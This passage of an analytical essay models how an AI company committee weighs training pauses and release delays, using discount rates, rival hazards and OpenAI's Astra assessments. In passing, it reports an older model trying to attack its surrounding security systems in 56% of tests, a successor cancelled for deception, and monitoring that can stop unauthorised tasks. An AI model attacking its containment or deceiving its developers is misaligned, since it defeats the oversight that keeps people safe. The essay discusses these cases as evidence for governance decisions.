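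Members' discount rates matter less than what they expect six weeks of testing to achieve. Someone who discounts at 1% but thinks the test would expose a dangerous model only one time in ten would run the test only if the risk were above 1.1%. Someone who discounts at 8% but trusts the test completely would run it at any risk above 0.9%, which makes the less patient member the more cautious of the two.

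Averaging the members' valuations would be very unlikely to make the committee break its plan. If it decides six weeks before a deployment to delay it by another six weeks, it will reverse that decision only if the benefit of the later deployment lies within a range less than 0.002% wide.

Discount rates matter more when a short delay prevents a distant harm. Cutting the chance of a harm of 100 in 40 years by one percentage point is worth 0.67 to the patient member and 0.04 to the impatient one. Delaying a benefit of 100 by six weeks reduces its value by 0.12 for the patient member and 0.92 for the impatient one, so only the patient member would accept the delay. But OpenAI and Anthropic mainly gave nearer dangers as their reasons, such as hacking, misuse and models that exceed their instructions.

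### What the decision-makers can observe

Deng and colleagues assume that everyone sees a single number that changes continuously. OpenAI's decisions about Astra relied on tests of several things, including how well it found security flaws, refused harmful requests and obeyed restrictions. A stopping rule for such a system would need a boundary in several dimensions, and members who agreed on every test result could still weigh the results differently.

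Evaluation results can also change abruptly. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical threshold. If the state can jump past a threshold, the committee may stop at a payoff quite different from the one it planned, and the earlier threshold formulas no longer hold exactly.

Tests also give an incomplete picture of the model. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. A model may also perform differently during testing. Astra got a perfect score on one public test of hacking ability, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of the material and built a new test from 20 more recent security flaws.

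Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and the newer Astra in none. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions. Within four weeks, the company had cancelled Astra's successor because it was deceptive.

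The model can keep a single state if that state is the committee's belief about the risk, as in the release problem. OpenAI does something similar when it treats an AI system as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. But the members must then share that belief, and given the quality of the evidence, they may well disagree.

Their discount rates are even harder to observe, and nobody appears to have measured them. OpenAI's directors are legally required to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, so they could not justify a rate of 8% by citing the returns investors expect. Their duty to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity does not specify how much to discount later benefits.

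### Steps that can be undone

All of the pauses were reversible. OpenAI restarted its training within weeks, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not stop work on later versions.

A committee that can restart a project gives up less by halting it than one that can't, so it should halt sooner than the halting model's thresholds imply. How much sooner depends on how expensive and slow it is to restart. OpenAI says the cost of its new security standards is great, and many projects involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

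Deployment was also partly reversible, because OpenAI ran Astra on its own computers and could withdraw it. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It monitored the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task that looked unauthorised. A company can learn from a limited release and widen access gradually, which makes some early deployment more attractive than it is in a theoretical model where deployment is a single final step. But withdrawing Astra, even on the same day, would not undo the damage from a successful attack.

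### Rivals who may move first

AI companies may lose the project to someone else if they wait, unlike the committees in the earlier sections, which can wait as long as they like. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports OpenAI's claim to have passed its competitor, and Amodei suggested in November that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it.

To add competition to the deployment model, suppose a rival could take the whole benefit at any time, with a constant yearly hazard λ. A member with discount rate r then acts like someone who discounts at r + λ, as with the hazard in the opening section. The table applies this to the earlier deployment example.

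| Hazard from the rival | Patient member (1%) | Impatient member (8%) | Committee, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 1.64 | 2.04 |
| 5% a year | 1.77 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 20% a year | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Competition makes every member favour deploying sooner and removes most of their disagreement, because their discount rates are small compared with the hazard of a rival releasing first. If that hazard is 20% a year, a six-week delay reduces the value of deploying by 2.4% for the patient member and 3.2% for the impatient one. AI companies can usually still earn something after a rival's release, in which case these figures overstate the effect of competition.

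A government rule that held back every company equally would remove the hazard. The committee would then wait until the system was worth about twice its cost, instead of 1.33 times, and the members' thresholds would again differ widely. It would therefore matter much more whose discount rate had the most influence, including within the agency that enforced the rule.

A company might also slow its rivals by example. Amodei presents Anthropic's pause partly as a way to persuade others to adopt similar practices. If the pause reduced the hazard from 20% to 5%, the committee's threshold would rise from 1.33 to 1.59. Amodei would also like legislation that lets a federal body decide when a pause in training is warranted, which would make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors' goodwill.

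OpenAI's framework says the company may relax its own requirements if a rival deploys a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that its caution then prevents less harm. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far competition can lower standards, but two companies that each stayed only slightly safer than the other's last release could still loosen their standards together if one misjudged the other.

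### Whether revised thresholds show inconsistency

OpenAI has changed its thresholds since publishing them in December 2023. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible but the framework as not much of a commitment, because it does not state how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

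The rule about halting development first applied in August 2026. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it classified Astra as Critical before the new version was ready. It had announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Not For Private Gain accuses the company of improvising its safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it described new safeguards in August before restarting its largest training run, although it continued smaller runs in the meantime. OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself, so it can end such a halt by writing them down.

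Averaging the members' valuations is a poor explanation for these changes. Over the roughly 32 months between the first framework and Astra's assessment, a committee whose members discount at 1% and 8% would reverse a plan for a six-week delay only if the later benefit fell within a range about 0.04% wide. Individual executives might themselves be inconsistent, with much more impatience about the near future than about the distant future, but combining their opinions differently would not necessarily remove that inconsistency.

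New information explains part of what happened, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security rules after the attack on Hugging Face and the first results for Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack (Fortune, 2026), but it later explained the training pause as a response to it.

The decision to release Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI published test results that supported the release, but it had not stated in advance which results would be good enough. A better record would contain each person's recommendation and risk estimate from when the company set the threshold, and again from when it changed it. Readers could then compare the two sets as follows.

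| Change in the record | Likely reason for the new threshold |
|---|---|
| Each person's preferences are the same, but the group's decision is different | Averaging of different discount rates |
| Estimates of the risk changed after a dated test or incident | New information |
| Different people took the decision | Change of membership |
| Estimates of the risk are the same, but a rival's plans or the company's finances changed | Competition or money |

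To count as new information, a test result should also be one that would have led the original group to choose the new threshold if they had known it. People asked this afterwards may give whatever answer is convenient, so they should write down in advance what would change their minds. The justifications that OpenAI's second framework requires already include something like this. Outside auditors could compare these justifications with later decisions without making sensitive details public.

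### Other reasons for wanting a different date

The same kind of record would help explain disagreements at a single meeting. Two executives who want different release dates may have the same discount rate but differ in age, financial interests, or beliefs about the risk or the competition.

Different beliefs about risk can easily explain a disagreement over six weeks. In the test example, a difference of opinion about how many faults the extra time would reveal was enough. The people closest to OpenAI's systems misjudged the danger in June, when they advised that there was no need to stop the test that ended in the attack.

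In Bostrom's model of people who care about their own survival, age strongly affects how long they would wait to launch. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Someone who does not discount the future and has 40 years left to live would wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. With 15 years left, they would wait 2.5 years and launch at a risk of 38%. A discount rate of 3% changes the 9.4-year wait by only about two years. An executive who cared mainly about humanity's survival would not have this reason to hurry.

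Financial interests are easier to document. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and that two directors appointed in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and described the change as streamlining ahead of the share sale. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team.

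Financial incentives do not always favour speed, though. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned launch, giving up whatever the model would have earned. This may reflect a concern for safety, but a company about to sell shares also has reason to avoid another public failure. OpenAI's new monitoring is also expensive, adding about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

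Competition can make patient people act impatiently, as the table of rivals shows. To check for this, the chair can ask members privately when they would deploy if every other company had to wait as well. If their answers move close together, they disagreed mainly about the competition. If the answers stay apart, the chair can ask members to answer again using agreed estimates of the risk and of what the delay would achieve. Any remaining differences may come from discount rates, although age and money could still account for some of them.
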